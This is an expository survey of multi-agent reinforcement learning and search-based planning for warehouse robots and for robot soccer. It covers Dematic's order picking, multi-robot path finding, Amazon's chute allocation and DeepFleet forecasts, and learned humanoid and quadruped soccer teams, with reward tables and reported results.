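Dematic, which builds warehouse equipment, worked with the University of Edinburgh on order picking, the collecting of items for customers' orders. Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022) describe the resulting system in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*. An order consists of order-lines, each naming an item and a quantity, and the aim is to complete as many order-lines per hour as possible.

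Warehouses organise this work in two ways. In a person-to-goods warehouse, people walk the aisles and take items off the shelves, while automated guided vehicles carry the items to a delivery point. In a goods-to-person warehouse, robots bring whole containers or shelves to people who stay in one place. Goods-to-person systems handle more items, but they cost more to install and are harder to adapt when demand changes.

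Person-to-goods picking is a difficult coordination problem because a picker and a vehicle have to meet at the same shelf. If one arrives early, it waits. If several go to the same shelf at once, they hold each other up. Krnjaic and colleagues treat every picker and every vehicle as an agent in a partially observable Markov game, and divide each decision into three levels:

1. A manager, which is a neural network, takes in the positions and targets of all the workers together with the current orders. It assigns each free worker a zone, such as an aisle.
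2. The worker's own policy chooses one item location within that zone.
3. A* search, a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path on a map, plans the route. A conventional controller then carries out the moves.

The zones give workers far fewer locations to choose from at a time. Krnjaic and colleagues' "Large" person-to-goods warehouse had 22 aisles, 1,276 item locations, 8 pickers and 16 vehicles. With 22 zones of equal size, a policy chooses among 58 locations at a time.

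The manager and the workers learn together. When the manager assigns zones at time $t$, its reward is the total that those workers earn on the way to their chosen locations:

$$r_t^{\text{manager}} = \sum_{i} \sum_{\tau=t}^{t+k_i} r_\tau^{\,i}$$

Here $i$ runs over the workers that have just received a zone, and $k_i$ is the number of steps that worker $i$ takes to arrive. The workers' own rewards are short enough to list in full:

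| Event | Person-to-goods | Goods-to-person |
|---|---|---|
| Picker puts an item or container on a vehicle | +0.1 to the picker | +0.1 to the picker |
| Vehicle receives an item | +0.1 to the vehicle | none |
| Vehicle completes a delivery | +0.1 to the vehicle | +1 to the vehicle |
| Each time step | −0.01 to both | −0.001 to both |

In the goods-to-person case, the picker is also a robot and earns an additional 0.1 for unloading a container. In a person-to-goods warehouse, a vehicle with a five-line order earns 0.5 for the items and 0.1 for the delivery. Without discounting, the time penalty cancels this reward after 60 steps, so the agents learn to finish orders quickly. The rewards contain no term for human safety, such as a penalty for passing close to a person or entering a crowded aisle at speed. Krnjaic and colleagues mention travel distance and energy use as objectives for future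 work, partly because these affect employees' welfare.

Action masks narrow the choices further by removing options from a policy's output before it selects one. A vehicle can choose only locations that hold items in its current order. A picker can choose only locations that vehicles are heading for, and only if no other picker is already on the way there. These masks speed up learning but make the policies somewhat less flexible. For example, a picker cannot walk ahead to an aisle where a vehicle will soon need help, because no vehicle has chosen a location there yet.

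### How much the learned policies gained

Krnjaic and colleagues compared their system with two rules that Dematic uses. Under "Follow Me", a group of vehicles follows one picker along a route that covers all the group's orders. The picker is always walking or picking, but may walk further than necessary. Under "Pick, Don't Move", each picker stays in one zone and serves the vehicles that enter it. Pickers walk less, but a picker whose zone holds few of the items in current orders has little to do.

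The next table gives order-lines per hour in the four person-to-goods warehouses. For each kind of learning, it shows the best of three variants, which differ in how workers of the same type share what they have learned.

| Warehouse | Learning with a manager | Learning without a manager | Follow Me | Pick, Don't Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,030.8 | 1,053.0 | 901.3 | 783.6 |
| Medium | 1,242.1 | 1,206.4 | 1,098.1 | 982.2 |
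| Large | 1,370.9 | 1,263.9 | 1,230.2 | 1,123.9 |
| Disjoint (two halves joined by a passage) | 803.5 | 739.8 | 568.4 | 677.4 |

In the Large warehouse, the best learned system picked 11.4% more than Follow Me and 22.0% more than Pick, Don't Move. Most of the gain over Follow Me came from the manager, since learning without one beat that rule by less than 3%. In the Small warehouse, which has only two aisles, the manager brought no benefit. The layout also affects which fixed rule is better. Follow Me did better in three of the warehouses but clearly worse in the divided one, where it keeps whole groups together across a long floor. An operator who relies on fixed rules has to choose and tune one for each site, while the learned system used the same method everywhere and was retrained for each layout.

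For goods-to-person picking, the team built an open-source simulator called TA-RWARE. It extends RWARE, a small research benchmark in which robots fetch shelves on a grid. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Warehouse Automation*, a student project by Allman, Thang and colleagues (2025), describes how each RWARE agent turns, moves forward, loads or unloads, or does nothing, and how the agents earn a sparse team reward, only for completed deliveries. TA-RWARE agents instead choose a target location and a fixed routine takes them there, so they learn task assignment rather than steering.

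In the larger TA-RWARE warehouse, a rule that gives each task to the closest vehicle made 67.1 deliveries per hour, while the best learned system made 86.0, or 28.2% more. Parameter sharing reduced deliveries when there was no manager. Workers that shared one network per type made 72.1 per hour, compared with 80.4 for workers with separate networks, because identical policies led them into collisions and deadlocks. With a manager to spread the workers across the floor, the shared networks reached 85.0.

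All of these figures come from simulation and are averages over the last 50 episodes of training. Dematic's simulator can represent real warehouses, and the layouts follow profiles of its customers, but the simulated human pickers are also agents and always follow their policies. A real picker may take a different aisle, stop to talk, or ignore an instruction that seems pointless. Each route is also a shortest path for one worker, and Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026) object in *CARVS* that the method does not deal with possible collisions between workers. Krnjaic and colleagues consider route planning a separate problem that complements theirs.

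### Planning routes for many robots at once

Multi-agent path finding is the problem of getting every robot to its goal without a collision. The standard version divides time into steps, and in each step a robot waits or moves to a neighbouring location. Two robots collide if they occupy the same location at the same time or swap places in the same step. Finding the best set of paths is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in practical time as the fleet grows. In a working warehouse, each robot gets a new goal as soon as it reaches its last one, so planning is continuous. Researchers call this lifelong multi-agent path finding.

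Conflict-based search is one of the main exact methods. It first plans the shortest path for each robot separately. If two robots would collide, it creates two versions of the problem, each forbidding a different one of the two robots from being in that place at that time, and plans again. It repeats this, always continuing with the version whose paths take the least total time, until it finds a set of paths with no collisions.

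In the aisle with a passing bay, the two robots' shortest paths both reach the middle cell at step 5. Conflict-based search therefore branches there, and keeps branching as the robots block each other in new places. It eventually finds the best possible plan, in which one robot pulls into the bay and the total is 23 moves. The plan also specifies which robot gives way, whereas two independent learners would have to work that out by trial and error.

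Exact search becomes too slow for large fleets, so many planners accept a less efficient solution. Prioritised planning orders the robots and plans their paths one at a time, with each robot avoiding the paths already fixed. It is fast, but it can fail where a solution exists, as it does in the aisle. If robot 1 is planned first, its path runs straight through and passes the bay at step 5. Robot 2 would have to be inside the bay by then, but it needs six moves to get there. Planning robot 2 first fails in the same way.

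A complete planner always finds a solution if one exists, given enough time. LaCAM, a recent search method, is complete but saves time by not requiring the best solution. Rolling-horizon planners instead save time by resolving only the collisions in the next few steps, which can leave robots deadlocked later.

### From PRIMAL to learning combined with search

PRIMAL, which Guillaume Sartoretti and colleagues published in 2019, replaced the central planner with a learned policy. Each robot chooses its next move based on its surroundings, so the computation for one robot does not grow with the size of the fleet. Training combined reinforcement learning with imitation of a central planner. Imitation teaches robots to give way to each other, which is hard to discover by trial and error, and reinforcement learning can then improve on that behaviour. AlphaStar combined imitation and reinforcement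 learning for the same reason.

PRIMAL2 (2021) extends the idea to the lifelong problem, and SCRIMP (2023) adds learned messages between robots. MAPF-GPT (2025) drops reinforcement learning and imitates planners on a much larger scale.

A policy of this kind gives each robot a probable move, but two robots may still choose the same cell, so software has to resolve the conflict. The policy may also do badly on a map that differs from those in training. A second line of work therefore plans paths with a search algorithm and uses learning to guide the search. *DEEPFLEET* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, attributes the latest advances in path finding to this combination.

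One form of guidance improves a planner called PIBT (priority inheritance with backtracking). At each time step, PIBT assigns robots their next cells in order of priority. If another robot occupies a chosen cell, that robot inherits the first robot's priority and must be assigned somewhere to go first. If it has nowhere to go, PIBT tries the first robot's next choice. Ordinary PIBT ranks a robot's choices by their distance to the goal, which sends many robots into the same busy aisle. A policy trained on what expert planners did in similar traffic can supply a better ranking, while PIBT still prevents two robots from entering the same cell. Rishi Veerapaneni and colleagues report that a simple imitation policy combined with a rule of this type outperformed large-scale imitation learning.

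Yulun Zhang and colleagues put the guidance into the map instead. Their model assigns a weight to each edge between two locations, so that a planner looking for routes with the lowest total weight avoids places where jams tend to form. LaGAT (2026) guides the search itself with a graph neural network, which processes the floor as a network of connected locations. *DEEPFLEET* notes that the benefit depends on the model's size, because a large network takes time that the search could otherwise use.

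### The case for central search

Decentralised policies are most useful when robots cannot share information, which is rarely the case in a warehouse. The operator owns the floor, draws the map and runs the wireless network, and a central server already has each robot's position, goal and load. It makes little sense to discard that information and have each robot infer its neighbours' plans from a few nearby cells.

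Search also has advantages that are hard to get from training. Planned paths are free of collisions in the planner's model, and software can check this before any robot moves. A complete planner will find collision-free paths if they exist. If the operator moves a rack or closes an aisle, the planner needs a new map, while a learned policy may need new training data and new tests.

A central planner can also use its overview to save work. Most warehouses store a product in several places, and a robot can collect any copy. *Many-to-Many Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery* (Schneider, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project sponsored by the warehouse automation company Symbotic, presents a planner that chooses the robot, task, pickup location and destination together. Even the paper's smallest case, with 40 robots, 120 tasks, 100 pickup locations and 200 destinations, has 96 million combinations.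 The planner avoids listing them all by storing four tables with 60,000 entries in total: travel times from robots to pickups and from pickups to destinations, and the valid pickups and destinations for each task.

The planner builds a first assignment by repeatedly taking the best-scoring valid combination. Until its time runs out, it then repeatedly removes a group of related tasks, reassigns them, and usually keeps the result if it is better. A path-finding algorithm turns the final assignment into routes. In simulated eight-hour shifts, the system completed up to 22,000 more tasks on average than an earlier planner that handles each task with one fixed pickup and one fixed destination. The gain depended on the layout and the amount of stock, and was as large as 38.8%.

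Schneider and colleagues' result shows how much a better assignment can achieve without any training. They compared planners with one another, so it does not show that search outperforms learning, but it does provide a stronger baseline than the fixed rules in Krnjaic and colleagues' experiments. The case for using MARL in warehouses would be strong only if it beat a planner of this quality.

Central search has its own weaknesses. *DEEPFLEET* reports that leading planners do well with simplified robots but struggle with realistic ones, which need time to accelerate, brake and turn. The planner also has to finish before the situation changes, which is especially hard when people work on the same floor.

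### When people work in the aisles

Li and colleagues studied warehouses where robots carry goods and people load and unload them. When a robot reaches a shelf, it stops until a picker has arrived and finished loading. In a narrow aisle, it blocks everything behind it, and nobody knows exactly how long it will stay. Most warehouses do not track their workers' locations because the equipment is expensive. The only information the planner receives about people is therefore whether a given robot is currently stopped for loading or unloading.

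The planner has one second, the length of a time step, to find new paths. If it takes longer, every robot stands still for that step. Li and colleagues call this a safe fallback, since stationary robots do not collide, but the fleet loses a second of work each time.

CARVS, their algorithm, combines an existing path planner with better task assignment. It starts from a greedy rule that sends each robot to the nearest task, and adds three changes:

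- When two robots on their way to pick up goods would have to pass through each other's positions, they can exchange tasks.
- Before planning the routes, CARVS checks whether each robot's goal is reachable. If a stopped robot blocks the way, the robot behind it goes to a waiting point where it will not cut off the rest of the floor.
- An empty robot gets a random first task. Under the greedy rule, robots that have just unloaded keep choosing shelves near the packing area and crowd it.

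CARVS uses no learning. The tests ran for 20,000 steps, or about five and a half simulated hours, with 10 to 100 robots and 50 people. Two of the four maps came from real warehouses. The tasks came from real records, which the team repeated ten times to make the problem hard enough. On the largest map with 100 robots, the reachability check and task exchange at least doubled the number of completed tasks compared with the greedy rule. The random first task raised that number by at least another 10%. On a smaller real layout, planning failures fell by about 91%.

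Older planners did much worse. On a small benchmark map, two families of planners fell below a tenth of their own best result once the fleet reached 100 robots, because their planning took too long. A third, TSWAP, nearly always finished in time but let robots swap targets freely, even when they were already carrying goods for a particular station. With 100 robots on the largest map, fewer than 2% of its successful delivery paths ended at the assigned station.

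Li and colleagues argue that MARL methods often cannot meet such time limits either, but their main experiments do not test this because they include no learned method. A trained policy can choose a move quickly, since most of its computing happens beforehand. It is less clear whether those moves keep the whole fleet moving when people stop robots at unpredictable times.

The model of human behaviour is also limited. Li and colleagues count only collisions between robots and do not treat people as obstacles. The simulated workers avoid the robots, walk at 1.5 metres per second, and take exactly ten seconds for each operation. CARVS handles the delays that people cause for robots, but any danger that robots pose to people is left to other parts of the system.

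### Amazon's learned allocation of chutes

In Amazon's sorting centres, robots carry packages to chutes, and each chute takes packages for one destination. If a destination has too few chutes, robots take its excess packages to a recirculation chute, and those packages have to pass through the system again. Demand changes during the day, so the operator has to keep reassigning chutes as they become free.

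Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, treat this as a Markov game in which each agent is a destination. No agent controls a robot. A destination observes how many of its packages have recirculated, how many chutes it has, and how many are available. It then requests between zero and ten more. If $a_i$ is that number, the reward is

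$$r_i = -(\text{packages in recirculation}) - 2a_i$$

so an extra chute pays off at once if it keeps more than two packages out of recirculation.

The agents share a limited supply of chutes, and each would like more than its share. The system learns one function $Q$ that estimates the return from giving a destination a certain number of chutes. It adds these estimates across destinations, which is a simpler combination than the mixing network in QMIX. An optimisation program then finds the best division of the $M$ available chutes:

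$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q(s_i, a_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \le M$$

Suppose three chutes are free and two destinations want them, with these estimated returns:

| Chutes received | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination A | −30 | −12 | −8 | −7 |
| Destination B | −20 | −9 | −4 | −3 |

Each destination would choose three chutes for itself, six in total, but only three are available. The program gives one to A and two to B, for a total of −16, the best possible with three chutes. The program enforces the supply limit, while the learned part only estimates what each division of the chutes is worth.

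According to Liu and colleagues, an earlier version of this system did better than the reactive rules that Amazon's sorting centres often use. But it had learned from one pattern of arriving packages, and its performance fell when the pattern changed, for instance with the season. The new version prepares for the worst of several patterns. The team sorted four years of arrival data into 21 groups by week of the year and changed the value that $Q$ learns to predict:

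$$y = \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P_g}\big[r(s,a;X)\big] + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $P_g$ is the arrival pattern of group $g$. The formula replaces the average reward with the reward under the group that is worst for that state and action. Suppose one allocation scores −5 in nine weeks out of ten and −60 in the tenth, while another scores −10 and −20 in those same weeks. The averages are −10.5 and −11, so ordinary training selects the first. The robust version uses the worst scores, −60 and −20, so it selects the second.

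The 21 groups also cover every mixture of their patterns, because the expected reward under a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' rewards and cannot be lower than the worst of them. In the large simulation, checking all 21 groups at every step would have taken about 924 hours of training on a 64-processor cloud machine. The team instead trained a second network to predict which group would be worst, and simulated only that one.

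The large simulation had 187 chutes and 120 destinations. Averaged over the 21 groups, the robust policy reduced the recirculation rate by 80% compared with the ordinary MARL policy. The number of recirculated packages fell by 34%, and throughput rose by 5.6%. The 80% figure appears in the paper's abstract, but the throughput figure better indicates how much more work the building would do.

The ordinary policy had trained on only one year of data, so part of the gain could come from the greater variety in the robust policy's training. But the robust policy still did better in a smaller simulation, with 10 chutes and 20 destinations, where both policies trained on the same nine groups. Its recirculation rate was 0.56%, compared with 2.16% for the ordinary policy. A version that trained on randomly chosen groups reached only 1.56%, which suggests that most of the improvement came from concentrating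 on the worst group. Policies trained and tested on a single group reached 0.53%, so preparing for all nine made the robust policy only slightly worse.

This robustness covers only changes in how packages are distributed across destinations and hours. Liu and colleagues assume that the total number of packages per day stays the same. The method does not prepare the policy for a day with twice as many packages, a broken conveyor or a failed robot. They also report consistent results in tests on patterns outside the 21 groups, but the mathematical argument does not extend to those patterns.

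### DeepFleet: forecasting what a fleet will do

DeepFleet is Amazon's best-known use of machine learning on a whole fleet. *DEEPFLEET* describes four neural networks that forecast the movements of warehouse robots, trained on records of real operations. Unlike the systems above, they do not use reinforcement learning, because they learn to predict what robots did and receive no reward for moving goods quickly. Amazon calls them foundation models, meaning general models that engineers can later adapt to particular tasks.

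The robot-centric model is the most accurate. It has 97 million parameters and was trained on about five million robot-hours of data. For each robot, it takes in the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor markers, the 100 nearest objects, and that robot's last five states and actions. It gives a probability for each possible next action, such as moving forward, turning, loading or waiting. Training penalises it by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the action the robot took. When a robot waits, the penalty is 0.22 if the model gave waiting a probability of 0.8 and 2.30 if it gave 0.1.

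This method is behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning. A robot stuck in a jam is as good a training example as one that avoids it. The model can therefore learn how jams form under Amazon's existing control software, but copying the robots' behaviour does not improve it. To forecast further ahead, Amazon applies the model to all robots, moves them one step in a simple simulation, and repeats. A fixed rule, not the network, prevents collisions in the forecast by making a robot wait if its predicted move needs a location that another has already reserved.

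The other three models organise the same kind of information differently. One connects each robot to the whole floor, one treats the floor as an image, and one treats it as a graph of linked locations. Amazon tested all four on seven days of data from seven floors that it had kept out of training. Each model forecast 60 seconds of movement:

| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error | Error in congestion delay |
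|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | about 5 million | 8.68 m | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | about 700,000 | 16.11 m | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | about 3 million | 25.02 m | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | about 2 million | 10.75 m | 14.22% |

The position error is the average distance between the predicted and the real path, after shifting the timing of the two to match as well as possible. Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way. If the real share is 20%, a relative error of 3.40% puts the forecast about 0.7 percentage points off. The robot-centric model therefore predicts congestion quite accurately, but its predicted paths for individual robots are almost nine metres off on average. The congestion forecast may be good enough to warn of a jam, but the position error is far too large for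 judging whether a robot will hit something.

The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and training data as well as design. The robot-floor model did predict the timing of loading and unloading more accurately than the robot-centric model. *DEEPFLEET* lists congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling as possible uses, and says that Amazon is still developing such applications.

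### What runs in real warehouses

Amazon's public statements about DeepFleet go further than its research paper. On 1 July 2025, Amazon announced that DeepFleet would coordinate its robots and improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. Francis (2025), in *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot*, reported the same day that Amazon expected this gain. A product page from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses the present tense, saying that the model coordinates thousands of robots and cuts their travel time by 10%. None of these sources explains how Amazon measured or estimated the figure. It may refer to an application built on the forecasting models, but the paper tests only the accuracy of their forecasts, not travel time.

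In the same announcement, Amazon said that it had deployed one million robots across a network of more than 300 facilities. Some, such as Hercules, lift up to 1,250 pounds (about 570 kg) of stock. Amazon describes another, Proteus, as able to move safely around employees. In June 2026, Davey reported in *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12bln Europe push* that Proteus worked at 25 sites in the United States and only in dock areas, where it moves carts of up to nearly 400 kg. Amazon plans to introduce a version for whole warehouse floors in Europe in the first half of 2027. Neither account specifies whether reinforcement learning played any part in training these robots.

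The published evidence for learned systems that assign work comes from simulation. Krnjaic and colleagues used Dematic's simulator and customer profiles, and Liu and colleagues used Amazon's arrival data, but neither team reports a trial in a working warehouse. No such trial is reported for CARVS either, although its maps and task records came from real warehouses. In the two projects with human pickers, the main results are order-lines per hour, completed tasks and planning failures, which don't show how close the robots would come to people.

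## Robot soccer: from simulated matches to real robots

The warehouse systems learn where robots should go and leave movement to fixed controllers. Soccer researchers have also trained robots to walk, turn, get up and kick, because these movements are hard to program well for legged robots. Some groups have added a trained policy that decides when to use each skill against an opponent. In 2025, a small team of four-legged robots used such a policy in real matches.

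### Motor control and strategy in one game

A legged robot adjusts its joints dozens of times a second to stay upright. A kick takes about a second, and a passing move can take tens of seconds. These decisions depend on each other. A plan that relies on long passes is useless if the robots cannot make them. Liu, Lever and colleagues point out in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) that a pass needs two players who expect the same move as well as one who can kick accurately.

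If a single policy controls every joint and earns reward only for goals, it has to learn all of this at once. A robot that falls after two steps never scores, so it gets no indication of which movements were better. Most systems therefore use a hierarchy, in which low-level skills control the body and a higher-level policy or set of rules chooses among them.

RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition that grew out of a 1996 initiative, has been the main testing ground. Its goal is a humanoid team that can beat the human World Cup champions by 2050. It has leagues for simulated players, wheeled robots and legged robots.

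*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) describes how researchers introduced learning into RoboCup one component at a time. In the two-dimensional simulation league, agents learned ball handling and defence. In the three-dimensional league, "layered learning" trained several skills, such as ball control and choosing a pass, and combined them in a hand-designed hierarchy. On real robots, researchers used reinforcement learning to tune the walking and kicking of four-legged players and to train motor control and dribbling for wheeled ones, but people still wrote most of the strategy.

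### Two-a-side football in simulation

Liu and colleagues tried to teach simulated humanoids everything from joint movements to teamwork. Each player's joints can move in 56 separate ways, called degrees of freedom, and the policy sets a target for each of them every 30 milliseconds. Players receive the positions of the ball and goals directly rather than finding them in a camera image. The rules are also simpler than in real football, with no fouls and a ball that bounces back from the edge of the pitch.

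Training had three stages:

1. The team trained a low-level controller to imitate 1 hour and 45 minutes of motion-capture recordings of human players. The controller turns a short numerical code, the "motor intention", into realistic joint movements. Later policies choose this code and leave the joints to the controller.
2. Separate policies learned four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant point. The team then trained a "drill prior" from each one, which reproduces the general behaviour without needing a particular target.
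3. Sixteen players learned the full game by playing each other, with two copies of one player against two copies of another.

In the third stage, a penalty keeps each player's policy $\pi$ close to a weighted mixture of the drill priors $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_4$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \beta_1\mu_1 + \beta_2\mu_2 + \beta_3\mu_3 + \beta_4\mu_4\big)$$

AlphaStar's training used the same measure of divergence to keep its play close to human play. Because the penalty uses a mixture, a player that dribbles much as in the dribbling drill incurs little penalty for not shooting at that moment. A separate penalty for each drill would push the player toward all four behaviours at once.

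The players also received small rewards for running toward the ball and moving it toward the goal. OpenAI chose most of its reward weights for Dota 2 by hand, but Liu and colleagues adjusted theirs through population-based training. From time to time, the weakest player copied the networks of another player, chosen at random, and continued with slightly altered reward weights and learning settings. Settings that produced winning players therefore tended to spread.

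Each population trained for 80 billion time steps over six weeks. After six hours, a player could recover from 80% of its falls. For roughly the first day, both teammates mostly chased the ball, and the ball's position affected a player's choices far more than the other players' positions did. Teamwork appeared later. By the end, exactly one teammate was near the ball in over 85% of the time steps used to measure division of labour, and 6% of touches were passes of at least five metres. Passing earned no reward of its own, so it developed because it helped teams win.

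The evidence for deliberate passing is weaker. In a five-second test, Liu and colleagues placed a teammate on one wing, where a pass would be useful. The passer kicked toward that side about 60% of the time, compared with roughly 50% expected from a player that ignored its teammate.

### Real matches, one against one

Haarnoja and colleagues moved from simulation to real robots but reduced the game to one player a side. They used the Robotis OP3, a humanoid that is 51 cm tall and weighs 3.5 kg, on a pitch of 5 by 4 metres. Fourteen motion-capture cameras tracked the positions of the robots and the ball. The policy received these positions along with readings from the robot's own sensors, and set target angles for 20 joints 40 times a second.

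The team first trained one policy to get up from the ground and another to score against an opponent that fell over almost immediately. It then trained a single policy for the whole game. At the start, this policy learned partly by imitating the two earlier ones, and its objective was to maximise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)] \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{skill}}\big)$$

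Here $Q$ is the expected return from an action, and $\pi_{\text{skill}}$ is the scoring policy when the robot is upright and the get-up policy when it is not. If the expected return is low, training raises $\lambda$ toward 1 and the robot mainly copies $\pi_{\text{skill}}$. Once the return passes a set threshold, $\lambda$ falls to 0 and the robot can improve on what it copied.

Training without the two earlier policies failed. When rewarded only for goals scored and conceded, the robots rolled along the ground and knocked the ball in with a leg. With the shaped reward, which included a penalty for lying down, they got up and then stood still.

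The policy trained against earlier versions of itself, taken only from the first quarter of training. When the team drew opponents from all saved versions, as in fictitious self-play, learning became unstable and the result was worse.

The learned policy moved much faster than the robot's standard controllers, even after the team had tuned their walking and turning:

| Movement | Standard controller | Learned, real robot | Learned, simulation |
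|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s | 3.19 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s | 0.73 s |
| Ball speed, standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s | 2.12 m/s |

With a run-up, the learned kick reached 2.77 m/s. In a test where the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation (70%) and 29 of 50 on the real pitch (58%). This difference could be due to chance. The real robot got up and kicked the ball every time.

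Haarnoja and colleagues call these movements safe, by which they mainly mean that the robot does not damage itself. Fast walking and kicking had broken gears in the knees, so they added a penalty for high knee torque and a reward for staying upright. They also smoothed each new command by combining 80% of the previous one with 20% of the policy's output, so a sudden change took about a quarter of a second to reach 89% of its full effect.

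In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of robot but removed the external cameras from the policy's input. The policy used the robot's joint and motion sensors and its head camera, whose images the software reduced to 40 by 30 pixels. A recurrent memory helped it keep track of things outside the camera's view. During training, the critic also received the true positions of the ball, opponent and goal, as in centralised training.

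The robots learned to turn their heads to follow the ball, although they were not rewarded for looking at it. A simple readout trained on the network's internal features could predict where the ball was after it had rolled out of view. With the camera alone, the robot walked as fast as the version that received exact positions, at 0.52 m/s. But it scored in 86% of penalty attempts in simulation and in only 40% of 20 real attempts. The version with exact positions dropped from 82% in simulation to 58% in real attempts. There were too few real attempts to measure reliably how much more accuracy the camera version lost.

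### A team of four-legged robots

In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained both the skills and how to choose among them, and ran both on real robots. Their main game has two attackers against one defender and ends when someone scores, the ball leaves the field or time runs out.

They trained three skills separately with PPO. Each is a network that receives its last 25 observations, covering half a second, and a two-dimensional command:

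- For walking, the command is the robot's desired velocity.
- For dribbling, it is the desired velocity of the ball.
- For kicking, it is the direction in which the ball should go.

Every skill outputs target angles for the robot's 12 joints 50 times a second, and a conventional controller adjusts the motors 200 times a second to reach them. Kicking needed a reward with two parts. Until the ball moves well enough in the commanded direction, the robot earns reward for getting behind it, facing the right way and striking it. After a good kick, the robot earns reward for standing still, because otherwise the reward would encourage it to keep chasing the ball it had just passed.

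The team policy makes only five decisions a second. Each time, it chooses to walk, dribble or kick in one of eight directions, or to stop, which gives 25 possible actions. Its inputs are the robot's heading, its own last action, and the relative positions of the ball, the goals and the other robots. The network has a recurrent memory. In 30 seconds of play, this policy makes 150 decisions per robot, while a policy that controlled the joints directly would make 1,500.

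Suppose the first attacker has the ball and its teammate is free on the right. The team policy in the first robot selects a kick to the right. The kicking skill then positions the body and swings the leg, and software keeps that skill active until the ball has moved away. Meanwhile, the second robot's copy of the team policy can select walking, so that the robot meets the ball further up the field.

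Su and colleagues originally included a fourth skill for stopping an incoming ball. The team policy used it occasionally early in training and later abandoned it, because the robot had to turn toward its teammate and then back toward the goal. Dribbling or kicking the moving ball straight away was quicker, so the researchers removed the skill.

### Training the team policy

The team policy learns with MAPPO, and attackers share one network. Its reward combines the result of the game with several smaller terms:

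| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | 1,000 |
| Conceding a goal | −1,000 |
| Ball leaves the field | −500 |
| Moving the ball toward the opponent's goal (position and speed) | 1 each |
| Closest teammate approaches the ball | 0.3 |
| Opponent is close to the ball | −5 |
| Robot falls over | −5 |
| Robot is too close to another robot | −3 |
| Robot is too close to the edge of the field | −0.3 |

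A robot in the half-metre strip along the edge also loses all its positive rewards. No term rewards passing or any other form of cooperation.

The reward therefore makes collisions and leaving the field less likely but does not rule them out. The penalty for being too close is also small compared with the reward for a goal. Ignoring discounting, it would have to apply in full at 333 consecutive decisions, or for about 67 seconds, to equal the value of one goal.

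In addition to this penalty, Su and colleagues used a hand-written rule that predicts the robots' positions and blocks walking commands that would lead to a collision. Other rules replace a dribble with walking toward the ball if the ball is too far away, and a kick with stepping on the spot. The same rules apply in training and on the real robots. Su and colleagues describe the collision check only for walking, so only the penalty would discourage collisions during dribbling and kicking.

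Attackers and defenders train in turns, using a form of fictitious self-play. While the attackers learn, the defenders' policies stay fixed, so the attackers do not have to adapt to opponents that are changing at the same time. Each training game uses a defender drawn at random from a pool. At first, this pool contains a policy that acts randomly and a hand-written one that always walks toward the ball. The attackers' score is

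$$s = \text{win rate} + 0.5 \times \text{draw rate}$$

The threshold in the one-against-one experiments was a score of 0.8, which a team gets if, for example, it wins 70% of its games and draws 20%. Once the attackers reach it, the system adds a copy of their policy to the attackers' pool and the defenders start learning.

In simulation, this led each side to develop tactics in response to the other's. The attackers learned to pass or run alone depending on the defender, and the defender learned to intercept passes and counterattack. In a later version, one attacker blocked the defender's path while the other moved behind them and passed forward.

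### What the quadruped tests measured

Su and colleagues compared their layered system with an end-to-end policy, a single network that controlled the joints directly and had no separate skills. In 1,000 simulated games against a static opponent, the layered system won 98.3% and the end-to-end policy won 37.5%. Both policies had also trained against a stationary opponent. The result is good evidence that separate skills make it easier to learn to control a ball and score, but it provides little evidence about tactics, because an opponent that never moves cannot intercept a pass.

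A harder test used a defender that chased the ball. The attackers won 89.2% of 1,000 simulated games when everyone started in the areas used in training. Their win rate fell to 81.9% when the defender could start anywhere in a larger area, and to 68.9% when the attackers could. This defender was also in the first training pool, so these games tested new starting positions more than new opponents.

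The real matches took place on a 10 by 8 metre field with three Unitree Go1 robots. The learned policies ran without further training. Each robot carried a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with laser light, and did its own computing. The robots sent each other their positions by radio, but no central computer chose their actions.

In one match, the two attackers passed and scored against the hand-written ball chaser. In another setup, the defender used a learned policy and a person replaced the second attacker. In one game the defender intercepted the ball and counterattacked, and in another the robot attacker passed to its human teammate, which led to a goal.

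These matches show that the system can work on real robots. Su and colleagues present them as individual cases and don't report a win rate, the number of falls or collisions, or measured distances between robots and people. The real system detects people by the height of the LiDAR points they reflect, but the training penalty and the collision rule both refer to other robots.

### Getting from simulation to a real pitch

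Sim-to-real transfer means training a policy in simulation and then running it on a physical robot. Simulators are fast, and falls in them don't damage any hardware, but their friction, motors and sensors never exactly match the real ones. A policy can come to rely on features of the simulator that the real robot and field don't share.

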